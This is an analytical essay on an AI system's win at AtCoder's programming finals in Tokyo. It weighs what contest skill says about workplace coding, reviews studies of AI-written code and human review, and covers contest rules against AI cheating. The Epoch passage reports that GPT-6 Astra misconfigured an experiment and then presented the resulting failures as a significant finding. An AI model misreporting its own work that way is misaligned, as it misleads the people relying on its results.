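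These sums leave out the cost of training the model. A Hacker News user asked how much money had gone into training the computer compared with the human. Charging the model's whole training cost to one contest would be unreasonable, since the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells to many customers. But the cost of any extra training for programming contests should count in full.

A third possible question is who gets the best result per attempt, which depends on what counts as an attempt. If only submissions count, AtCoder's server has a record of them. At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's system needed only one submission for every problem except the hardest. The human teams also mostly needed only one for the problems they solved, according to a Hacker News commenter who had looked through the scoreboard. But a system can discard thousands of drafts before submitting one. If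 every draft counts, a system that gets one in a hundred right could win the match and still be far worse per attempt than tour1st.

OpenAI could settle the questions of cost and attempts without another contest by publishing how many programs the system wrote for each problem, how many were correct, and what the computing cost. Better still, it could rerun the July model, unchanged, on the same five problems with one attempt at each, then ten, then a hundred, repeating each test several times to even out luck. A newer model would not be a fair substitute, because its training data may include the solutions. For the next match, AtCoder could announce a spending limit in advance, perhaps the price of a finalist's day, and have an independent observer check it. The most important figure for Tokyo is the budget below which the system fails to solve either D or E, because with any less to spend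 it would have lost to tour1st.

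## The view that contests say little about programming work

Understanding AI called Tokyo probably the last realistic chance for humans in a programming contest, but also said that human programmers "aren't obsolete", at least not yet. Both claims can be true, because a contest covers only part of what programmers do for a living. An AtCoder problem has an exact statement, and competitors start from an empty file and learn at once whether their program is right. A programmer at a company may start from a vague complaint and a million lines of other people's code, and may wait months to learn whether a change was a good idea. On this view, OpenAI's win shows that AI has mastered the best-defined part of the job but is weak evidence about the rest.

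### A billing complaint and a contest problem

Suppose a company sells a basic plan for $30 a month and a full plan for $90, both paid in advance. A programmer receives a message that customers who upgrade mid-month are complaining about paying twice. One of them paid $30 on 1 June and another $90 when upgrading on 11 June, a total of $120 for June.

The company has at least two fair ways to fix this. The customer has 20 unused days of the basic plan, worth $20, and 20 days of the full plan cost $60, so the company could charge $40 on 11 June and the usual $90 on 1 July. Or it could start a new month on 11 June, charge $90 less the $20 credit, and take the next payment on 11 July. The right choice depends on facts the programmer can't find in the code alone: what the contract promises, what the sales staff have been telling people, and whether the accounts department can handle billing dates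 that move.

Once somebody has chosen the first option, the calculation would be simple enough for a beginners' contest. The program multiplies the price difference by the number of days remaining and divides by the number of days in the month: (90 − 30) × 20 / 30 = 40.

But the job isn't finished. The company may already have issued a tax invoice for the first $30. Another program may calculate sales commissions from the same payments, and the same code may also handle annual plans. Someone has to decide whether to refund everyone who overpaid last year. A wrong fix might also pass all the company's tests, since none of them seems to cover upgrades.

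| | Contest problem | Billing complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stated exactly | Several fair answers, and someone has to choose |
| Starting point | An empty file | Years of other people's code |
| Check | Hidden tests, with an immediate verdict | A colleague's review, then customers' reactions |
| Cost of a mistake | Five penalty minutes in Tokyo | Refunds, wrong tax, lost customers |
| Afterwards | Nobody needs the program again | Later changes have to work with it |
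| Usual difficulty | Finding the method | Finding out what people want and what else the change affects |

A model could also do much of this, such as asking which option the company prefers and searching the code for everything that uses the payments. The contest didn't test whether it would do so, so the evidence has to come from tasks more like the billing complaint.

### How AI does on real tasks

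Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

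Epoch published results for six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

One of the October failures shows that the models lacked the ability to notice their own mistakes. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A contest judge would have caught such a mistake at once, but here Astra had to find it without one.

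However, a model can fall short on every task while meeting most of the requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only about 2 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per requirement, it would succeed about 36 per cent of the time. So models could go from finishing almost no tasks to finishing a good number without a dramatic change in their average score. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and a test that excludes tasks AI can do will tend to show AI failing at the rest.

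Epoch's tasks are also only partly about programming, and Hong and colleagues found that the models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) is a closer test of programmers' work because it uses private code licensed from real companies. Its tasks involve areas such as billing, tax and moving customers between systems. The best entrant, Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, completed 38.8 per cent of its runs. That is far below the perfect score in Tokyo, although the benchmark had only ten tasks, so a few different tasks could have changed the figure a lot.

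OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the use of agents by the company's researchers. In October 2026, agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

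That last figure is striking because inference code, like a contest program, has to be fast as well as correct. It also has to fit into a large existing system, and the agents may fail at that part. These percentages depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. Researchers probably keep back tasks that look hopeless, which makes the agents look better, and they may assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a doubling in seven months means any figure for what AI can't do at work will soon be out of date.

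OpenAI maintained that humans were still central to AI development, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but some researchers were also using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. A company that spends that much on agents has a strong incentive to do without researchers if it can.

### What happens when AI writes most of the code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before adopting. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company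 met its target.

AI may not have caused the whole rise, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. This comparison would remove the effect of anything everyone did, such as splitting work into smaller pieces to please the boss. By this stricter estimate, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The developers don't seem to have inflated their output artificially, since the typical pull request got larger and most of the gain did not come from extra working days.

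By the end, AI wrote about 90 per cent of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. If writing them had been nearly all of the job, this could have raised output about tenfold, but output roughly doubled at most. Presumably the developers still spent much of their time deciding what to build, explaining it to the AI and checking the results.

The gain was also much smaller in older projects. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by about 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 and by about 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. This difference fits the view that contests, where everyone starts from an empty file, leave out something important. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so He and colleagues couldn't tell whether age was the cause.

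With the extra changes, each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. By the end, people reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points to a similar pattern in 224 organisations with AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests made without AI, and the rate for those made with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were leaving about a third as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had left on changes in early 2024. The comment rate on other changes had also fallen, by a little over half.

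At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes after software took over much of the reviewing. This counts against the view that careful human review is indispensable, and one could conclude that people were a bottleneck that companies are right to remove. However, a billing mistake that no one notices for a year would not show up as an undone change, and somebody at the company would still have to answer for it.

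### From more code to finished software

Pull requests are only one step towards a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared what each developer did after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active developer did after the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

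| Measure | Level after adopting all three, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A developer could produce 17 times as much code and release only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with "weak links". Each step in producing software needs both the output of the previous step and some human effort, and AI can multiply only the output.

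Their model has a standard formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. Let X be what AI helps produce and H the human effort at the next step, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, output is

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other: (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If H stays at 1 and AI doubles X, output rises by 21 per cent. If AI multiplies X by ten, output rises by 26 per cent, and an unlimited amount of X would raise it no further. In this model, a tool that writes programs infinitely fast is hardly more useful than one that writes them ten times as fast, unless H also changes.

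The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps were appearing overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or people hadn't found them yet.

The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where a small tool may be valuable without a public release. The data from GitHub and from He and colleagues' company predate July 2026, so they reflect weaker tools than the system that won in Tokyo. The formula might still hold for better models, but H might not stay at 1 if AI also takes over reviewing and releasing.

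### A contest with unlimited AI

ISUCON, a Japanese contest, is closer to ordinary programming work than AtCoder is. Each team gets a slow web service and has eight hours to speed it up. In 2026, 856 teams registered, and the organisers let them use as much AI as they liked. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), one of the problem's creators, describes how the organisers tried to keep human judgement useful.

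Many people reported that AI tools could quickly beat the winning scores on problems from earlier ISUCON contests. The organisers feared that the contest would come down to who could spend the most on coding agents. They considered a ban but concluded that they could not really enforce one. They also felt that in a contest that allows any method, the fastest team should win.

In 2026, ISUCON's organisers left out the contest's best-known trap, partly because AI tools now fix it instantly. The trap is a program that fetches a list of, say, 50 photos with one database query and then sends another query for each photo, when one or two queries in total would do. The organisers instead put much of the difficulty outside the source code, in server settings, logs and the distances between machines.

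The service was a photo-sharing site with users in Asia, Europe and America, and at the start its only database was in Asia. A router delayed traffic between regions by 100 milliseconds, so if a server in Europe sent 20 queries to the database one after another, the user would wait at least two seconds, however fast the program was. Users who got through the site's entry step within a quarter of a second invited two friends each, while those who took two seconds or more invited nobody. Even three such queries in a row would take at least 300 milliseconds, too long for the highest invitation rate.

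The intended solution was to divide the data so that each region had its own, ideally in memory, and didn't need to contact the others. An agent that only read the program might spend hours improving code that made little difference, though it could also measure the delay, either unprompted or on a teammate's instruction. According to whywaita, tools without the right information would work on the wrong improvements, and teams needed judgement to choose what to do in the time available.

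This is good evidence of what experienced organisers thought AI was bad at. But such predictions can be wrong. The AtCoder Heuristic problem was designed to favour people and failed to do so. The contest was also between teams of people using AI, so we can't tell from a strong team's score how much its human members added.

However, the organisers received 118 questions during the contest, and agents appeared to have written some of them. These messages quoted the relevant rules, listed what the team would leave unchanged and promised to do nothing without permission. The Japanese was stiff, but whywaita found the questions well organised and easy to answer. This hints that such agents might also ask for clarification at work, for example about which of two refunds a billing department wants.

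### The case that contest skill carries over

Someone who thinks the match matters can accept that programmers do many things besides solving puzzles and still argue that finding a new method is the hardest of them. On this view, an AI that can do the hardest part should soon manage the rest. Results in theoretical computer science that autumn supported this argument much more strongly than another contest win could have.

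In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which can be pictured as a row of n switches with a list of conditions, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 17 is on". The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰, so no computer can try them all.

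Cleverer methods were known, but their running time still grew exponentially. The hypothesis said that this was unavoidable: for some fixed number c above zero, every method would need about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, for instance, every ten extra switches would double the time. The refutation means that there is no such c. Anthropic's AI also found a method, and the company published it as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so on the whole it takes more and more extra switches to double the time as the problem gets bigger. (The method may still be far too slow to be practical, and the famous question of P versus NP remains open.)

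The 3-SAT work resembles the AtCoder contest in that the AI had a precisely defined problem and looked for a faster way to solve it than the obvious one. However, the AtCoder problems had known solutions, while generations of researchers had failed to find a faster-growing speedup for 3-SAT. The results also count against the idea that AI succeeds only by applying familiar techniques. When OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate hard problems, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof contained a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 quantum computing conjecture by the third day of its run, as Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

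So AI's skill at exact problems extends to ones that take more than a few hours, but a computer can still check the answers. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step, which serves much the same purpose as AtCoder's judge. No software can check which refund is fair in the same way. It's also unclear how much training for contests helped, because the theory results came from later models than the one that competed in Tokyo.

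OpenAI's results that October show how much skill at hard mathematical problems can differ from skill at programming work. Its AI overturned a central hypothesis of computer science in the same month that its agents failed three quarters of their inference-coding tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the company may have used a stronger model and far more computing on the hypothesis. But if mathematical difficulty were what held agents back at work, one would expect the AI to have done better on the coding tasks than on the hypothesis.

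Defenders can also point out that the leading labs already rely on AI for most of their code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind said so in October 2026. But the lab also said that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. This fits what He and colleagues found at a company where AI was responsible for nine pull requests in ten. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to its share of the work, because a programmer may spend a morning working out what to ask for and write none of the resulting code.

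### Do contest scores predict performance at work?

Both sides can agree that AI has improved at contests and at programming work over the past two years. They disagree about whether an employer can learn anything from a model's contest score about how well it will do the job. The useful comparison is between models of about the same age, because a newer model will usually be better than an older one at both.

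The available comparisons suggest that model rankings can change considerably with the type of task. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software engineering index, against 167 for Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a benchmark of tasks from eleven valuable fields, but called it bad at software engineering. In Hong's November test, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's own work, although the two were about level on Epoch's general index.

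These figures give the sceptics some support, but none is a contest score, and all compare a few models from the top of the range. Top models have similar general ability, so small differences in training can decide which comes first. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, though it matters a great deal for who becomes a professional.

A proper study of whether contest scores predict performance at work would need perhaps 30 models from several companies, each with the same simple harness and the same budget. With only ten, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.5 between contest and work scores; with 30, anything above about 0.36 would be statistically significant. The contest scores are easy to get, with new problems and an automatic judge. For the work scores, companies would have to supply real requests, including vague ones, and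 someone to answer the models' questions. Engineers who didn't know which model had done the work would grade it, and check six months later how much trouble it had caused. The researchers would compare models released around the same time and see whether contest scores predicted anything that a general benchmark did not.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that contest skill itself helps, because companies that train models well for contests may also train them well for everything else. A training experiment could separate these two explanations. The smaller Nemotron model is a good candidate because training on contest problems more than doubled its olympiad score. Researchers could compare the versions from before and after that training on a set of work tasks, easy enough for a small model to complete some of them. They would also need a third version trained equally on other material,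 in case any extra training would have helped. If the contest-trained version did better on these tasks than the other two, that would be direct evidence that the skill carries over.

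## Whether human contests keep their purpose

Most people who enter programming contests want to win, to improve or to spend a few hours on good problems, and some feel that AI has spoiled this. In *About AI and the future of CP*, posted on the Codeforces forum, lowtune (2025) wrote that competitive programming had "started to seem meaningless" and asked what enjoyment and challenge are left if an AI scores higher than most of the people in a contest.

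Others think AI makes little difference. ko_osaga (2024), in *Rumination on AI and competitive programming*, argued that competitive programming was "useless" anyway, so AI couldn't kill it. Whoever sets a problem can already solve it, so people don't enter contests to find answers the world needs. ko_osaga had recently enjoyed some Sudoku competitions despite knowing that a computer could beat everyone there in a second.

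The finalists in Tokyo seem closer to ko_osaga. Before the match, 19 of the 24 people on AtCoder's two lists of finalists gave an aim for the event, and only two mentioned AI. ksun48 hoped to "Lose gracefully to LLMs", and nikaj hoped to stop AI from winning. The rest mostly wrote about the title, their own past results or doing their best. MathGorilla had come to meet stronger competitors. terry_u16, who spends holidays on contests or fighting games, wrote "Maybe I just like competing with others." But AtCoder hadn't asked about AI, and anyone who had already lost interest in contests would not have been on the lists.

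AI can take away the kind of enjoyment described in one of the answers. Asked what types of problems they enjoy, yokozuna57 replied, "Problems that only I can solve." A finalist can still be the only person to solve a problem, but an AI will probably have solved it too.

Most of the reactions reported after the match came from people who hadn't competed in it, such as Dębiak. Despite the shock, maroonrk wrote another Grand Contest in November.

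Some organisers have stopped holding their contests. The Atari Homebrew Awards, for new games that hobbyists write for old Atari machines, ended in November 2026 after eight years. *AI kills another coding competition* (Chalk, 2026) reports that the reason was a lack of interest in "giving awards to the output of large language models". People write these games at home, so the judges see only the finished product.

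### How far the chess comparison fits

Computers have been able to beat the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still play chess, watch it and pay for it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that for a short time a person and a computer together could beat either one alone. Today, any player would do worse by ignoring the computer's advice. People still enjoy watching two humans play, but the blog expresses doubt that they would also enjoy watching mathematicians who are weaker than AI.

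Programming contests are more like chess than mathematics in this respect. Other people can use a new theorem, so it matters who can supply it first. A solution to problem D has no use outside the contest, so tour1st's solution didn't become less useful when OpenAI's system found another.

The comparison with chess is weaker when it comes to opponents. In *AI might erase CP, but not us*, a former competitor points out that chess players compete against someone else, while programmers in a contest solve the problems independently. A programmer could solve the same five problems alone at home. The other entrants mainly provide a ranking, so a programming contest may lose more than chess does when everyone knows a machine would come first. Sudoku competitions are a closer match, because their competitors also work separately on puzzles that a computer can solve instantly. These competitions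 have survived, though with much less money and attention than chess.

Chess is also easier to watch, because viewers see every move and computer analysis shows who is ahead. In Tokyo, viewers could not see most of what the finalists were doing.

Without a large paying audience, contests need other sources of money, and some of it now comes from AI companies. OpenAI sponsored the finals. In August 2026, AtCoder also began licensing users' submitted programs to AI companies as training data, unless the users opt out (AtCoder, 2026). It considers this necessary to keep its contests free. Competitors may therefore be helping to train the models that beat them, and the contests would be harder to fund if AI companies lost interest.

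### Online contests and the rules on AI

Most coding contests take place online, where an entrant can secretly ask a model for the answer. When Codeforces introduced its AI rule, The Decoder noted that chess and Go players still face each other directly, but this is much harder to ensure in anonymous coding contests.

The main rules are now as follows.

| Contest | Generative AI | Date of the rule |
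|---|---|---|
| AtCoder's regular Algorithm rounds | Banned, except to translate the problem | October 2025 |
| AtCoder's short Heuristic contests | Banned, except for translation and approved code completion | 29 August 2026 |
| AtCoder's long Heuristic contests | Broadly allowed, but not automated trial and error; separate divisions planned | No date yet for the divisions |
| Codeforces rounds | Banned for working out solutions; translation and minor code completion allowed | 2024 |

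AtCoder has tightened its rules as models have improved. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024) exempted the Grand Contests from AtCoder's AI restrictions because the company planned to use only problems that AI could not solve. Less than a year later, in October 2025, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended the ban to the Grand Contests. Those contests had therefore been exempt for the first nine months of the year in which the Tokyo finalists qualified.

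The current Algorithm rules bar entrants from using AI during a contest to summarise a problem, find a bug or convert a program from one programming language to another, according to AtCoder (2025). Entrants may use AI to translate text, but only with a fixed prompt that tells the model to provide only the translation. They may also use code that AI wrote before the contest began.

Heuristic contests used to be much more open to AI use. In June 2025, AtCoder (2025) still approved of entrants asking AI for ideas or having it write code from a description. The rules banned only automation, such as having a model repeatedly improve a program based on its scores.

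By July 2026, that line had become hard to draw. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some ordinary chat services, given a standard prompt, would improve a program, run it on test cases and improve it again without being told to. Users can't easily tell what such a service does internally, so they could break the rule without knowing it. AtCoder first planned to allow these services in long contests, but on 30 July it announced that it was considering separate divisions instead.

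The ban in short contests followed a month later. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two main reasons: entrants' own reasoning was having less effect on their results, and people who could afford expensive AI plans had an advantage. AtCoder still allows code completion, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, because Heuristic programs are long. It bans code completion in Algorithm rounds, where a comment can serve as a prompt. In the earlier example of counting pairs that add up to 1,000, an entrant could type the comment "keep a table of how often each number has appeared" and get most of the program.

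### Can anyone enforce a ban?

Codeforces has a similar rule but admits it can't fully enforce it. Under the rule, as posted by MikeMirzayanov, two matching programs count as evidence of cheating unless the code was already public. This can catch two people who submit the same output from a model, but not someone who asks the model to write it differently. When a user raised this problem, someone who seems to be an organiser replied that they also couldn't tell whether an entrant was working alone or getting ideas from a large team, and that they relied on most people following the rules.

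After a Codeforces round at the end of 2025, one competitor rose from 3,141st to 3,017th place when the site removed suspected cheats. ink65536 (2026), in *Goodbye 2025*, blamed AI for all 124 removals, about 4 per cent of the people who had ranked above the competitor. But some of those removed may have copied from each other instead, and others may have used AI without getting caught, so the true share of AI cheats could be lower or higher.

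A change of 124 places hardly matters to someone ranked around 3,000th. In 2024 AtCoder also thought that AI had no significant effect on ratings overall, but said it had greatly reduced people's enjoyment. This is probably because honest competitors who lose now have to wonder whether the people ranked above them used AI.

Among top competitors, a single cheater can do much more damage, because places in the onsite finals depend on online results. If someone used AI to win a Grand Contest, the honest winner would drop to second and lose 25 qualifying points, which was the gap between tour1st and peti1234, who got the last qualifying spot for Tokyo. The cheater would probably do badly in the final, with organisers in the room, but would already have taken someone's spot.

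Chess faces the same risk. According to FIDE's *Road to Weissenhaus 2027* (2026), players from online events will fill the last three places in the open field of an eight-player world championship in a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. But organisers can compare a suspected chess cheat's moves, perhaps forty in a game, with a computer's choices. A programmer submits a finished program for each problem, which may contain little evidence of who had the idea.

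The problem seems to be worse in "capture the flag" security contests, where entrants break into deliberately weak systems to find a hidden piece of text. In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a former winner of Australia's largest such contest argues that AI has broken the open format and that the scoreboard no longer cleanly measures human skill.

### Letting AI in

If organisers can't keep AI out, they can try to design contests in which people still matter when they use it. *I'm running a programming contest* (Royalty, 2026) describes one attempt, the three-day ICFP Programming Contest, which began two weeks after the match in Tokyo. The organisers didn't want the winning strategy to be leaving an agent to run unmonitored for 72 hours, so they invented a programming language in which little men walk across a two-dimensional page, carry out the instructions they step on and exchange data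 through pipes that the programmer draws. No model could have been trained on much code in this language, and the layout calls for spatial reasoning.

Like ISUCON's design, this one may stop working as models improve. AtCoder's plan for long Heuristic contests doesn't depend on finding problems that AI is bad at, because entrants would choose between a human-only division and one that allows AI. Both divisions would have the same problem and shared standings, but separate ratings. According to AtCoder's *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), a survey about the plan, the AI division would allow services that anyone can buy but not systems built to win these contests, such as ALE-Agent. AtCoder still sees the contest as one in which humans solve problems.

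A human-only division would protect people who want to compete without AI, provided that others don't enter it and cheat. It wouldn't address the price of the best AI plans, so AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would be the only AI allowed during a contest. If everyone had the same model and credit, differences in their scores would come from how they used the AI and from luck.

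### Training and jobs

AI does less harm to the value of contests as training, because someone who practises to learn gains nothing by cheating. AtCoder's and Codeforces' restrictions on AI don't apply to practice on old problems, so a learner can ask a model to explain a solution.

Contest problems also seem useful for teaching. *Competitive Programming as a Source for Problems and Tools for CS1* (2026) describes a first programming course in which students who used a site with contest-style problems did substantially better than those who didn't. Students who put in more effort also did better. This wasn't an experiment, and keen students would probably have used the site more and done well anyway. But the course didn't emphasise competition, so any benefit from the problems doesn't depend on whether a human or an AI would win a contest.

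Fewer people may want to practise. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, which bans all generative AI from a security contest, argues that beginners lose motivation when others use ChatGPT to solve a challenge at the first attempt. Even so, a student club at the Institute of Science Tokyo held two contests in November and December 2026, using problems its members had written to learn problem-setting. One of the organisers, n3 (2026), explained in *【writeup】作問ハッカソン 2026 を開催しました！！* that the report was late because n3 had been taking part in an AtCoder Beginner Contest.

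A high rating from online contests is now weaker evidence of skill for employers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and 20 of them can earn a high rating on their own. If 2 per cent of the other 980 get one by using AI, about 40 applicants will have high ratings, and about half of those won't have the skill. The rating is still useful for choosing whom to interview, since an employer can watch 40 people solve a problem in person much more easily than 1,000. Results from onsite finals are more trustworthy, but AtCoder invites only 24 people a year.

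An honest rating may also be worth less to an employer who wants someone to do exactly what AI can now do. It would still show that a person can concentrate for hours and learn difficult material, much as a good degree does even if the graduate never uses the subject at work.

### The 2027 finals

AtCoder is already selecting finalists for 2027. The 2026 Heuristic contests that count towards the next World Tour Finals include one in February (atcoder_official, 2026, *THIRD Programming Contest 2026(AtCoder Heuristic Contest 061) Announcement*) and another in April. AtCoder doesn't seem to have announced a date for the finals or another match against AI.

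In its July survey, AtCoder said it was considering either banning contestants' use of AI in onsite Heuristic contests, including the World Tour Finals, or limiting it much more tightly than in the planned online AI division. Neither option would rule out another exhibition match, because OpenAI's system competed in Tokyo as an extra entrant, not as a finalist's tool. But a new match in the Algorithm Division would need harder problems to show how much AI had improved, since the system already has full marks.
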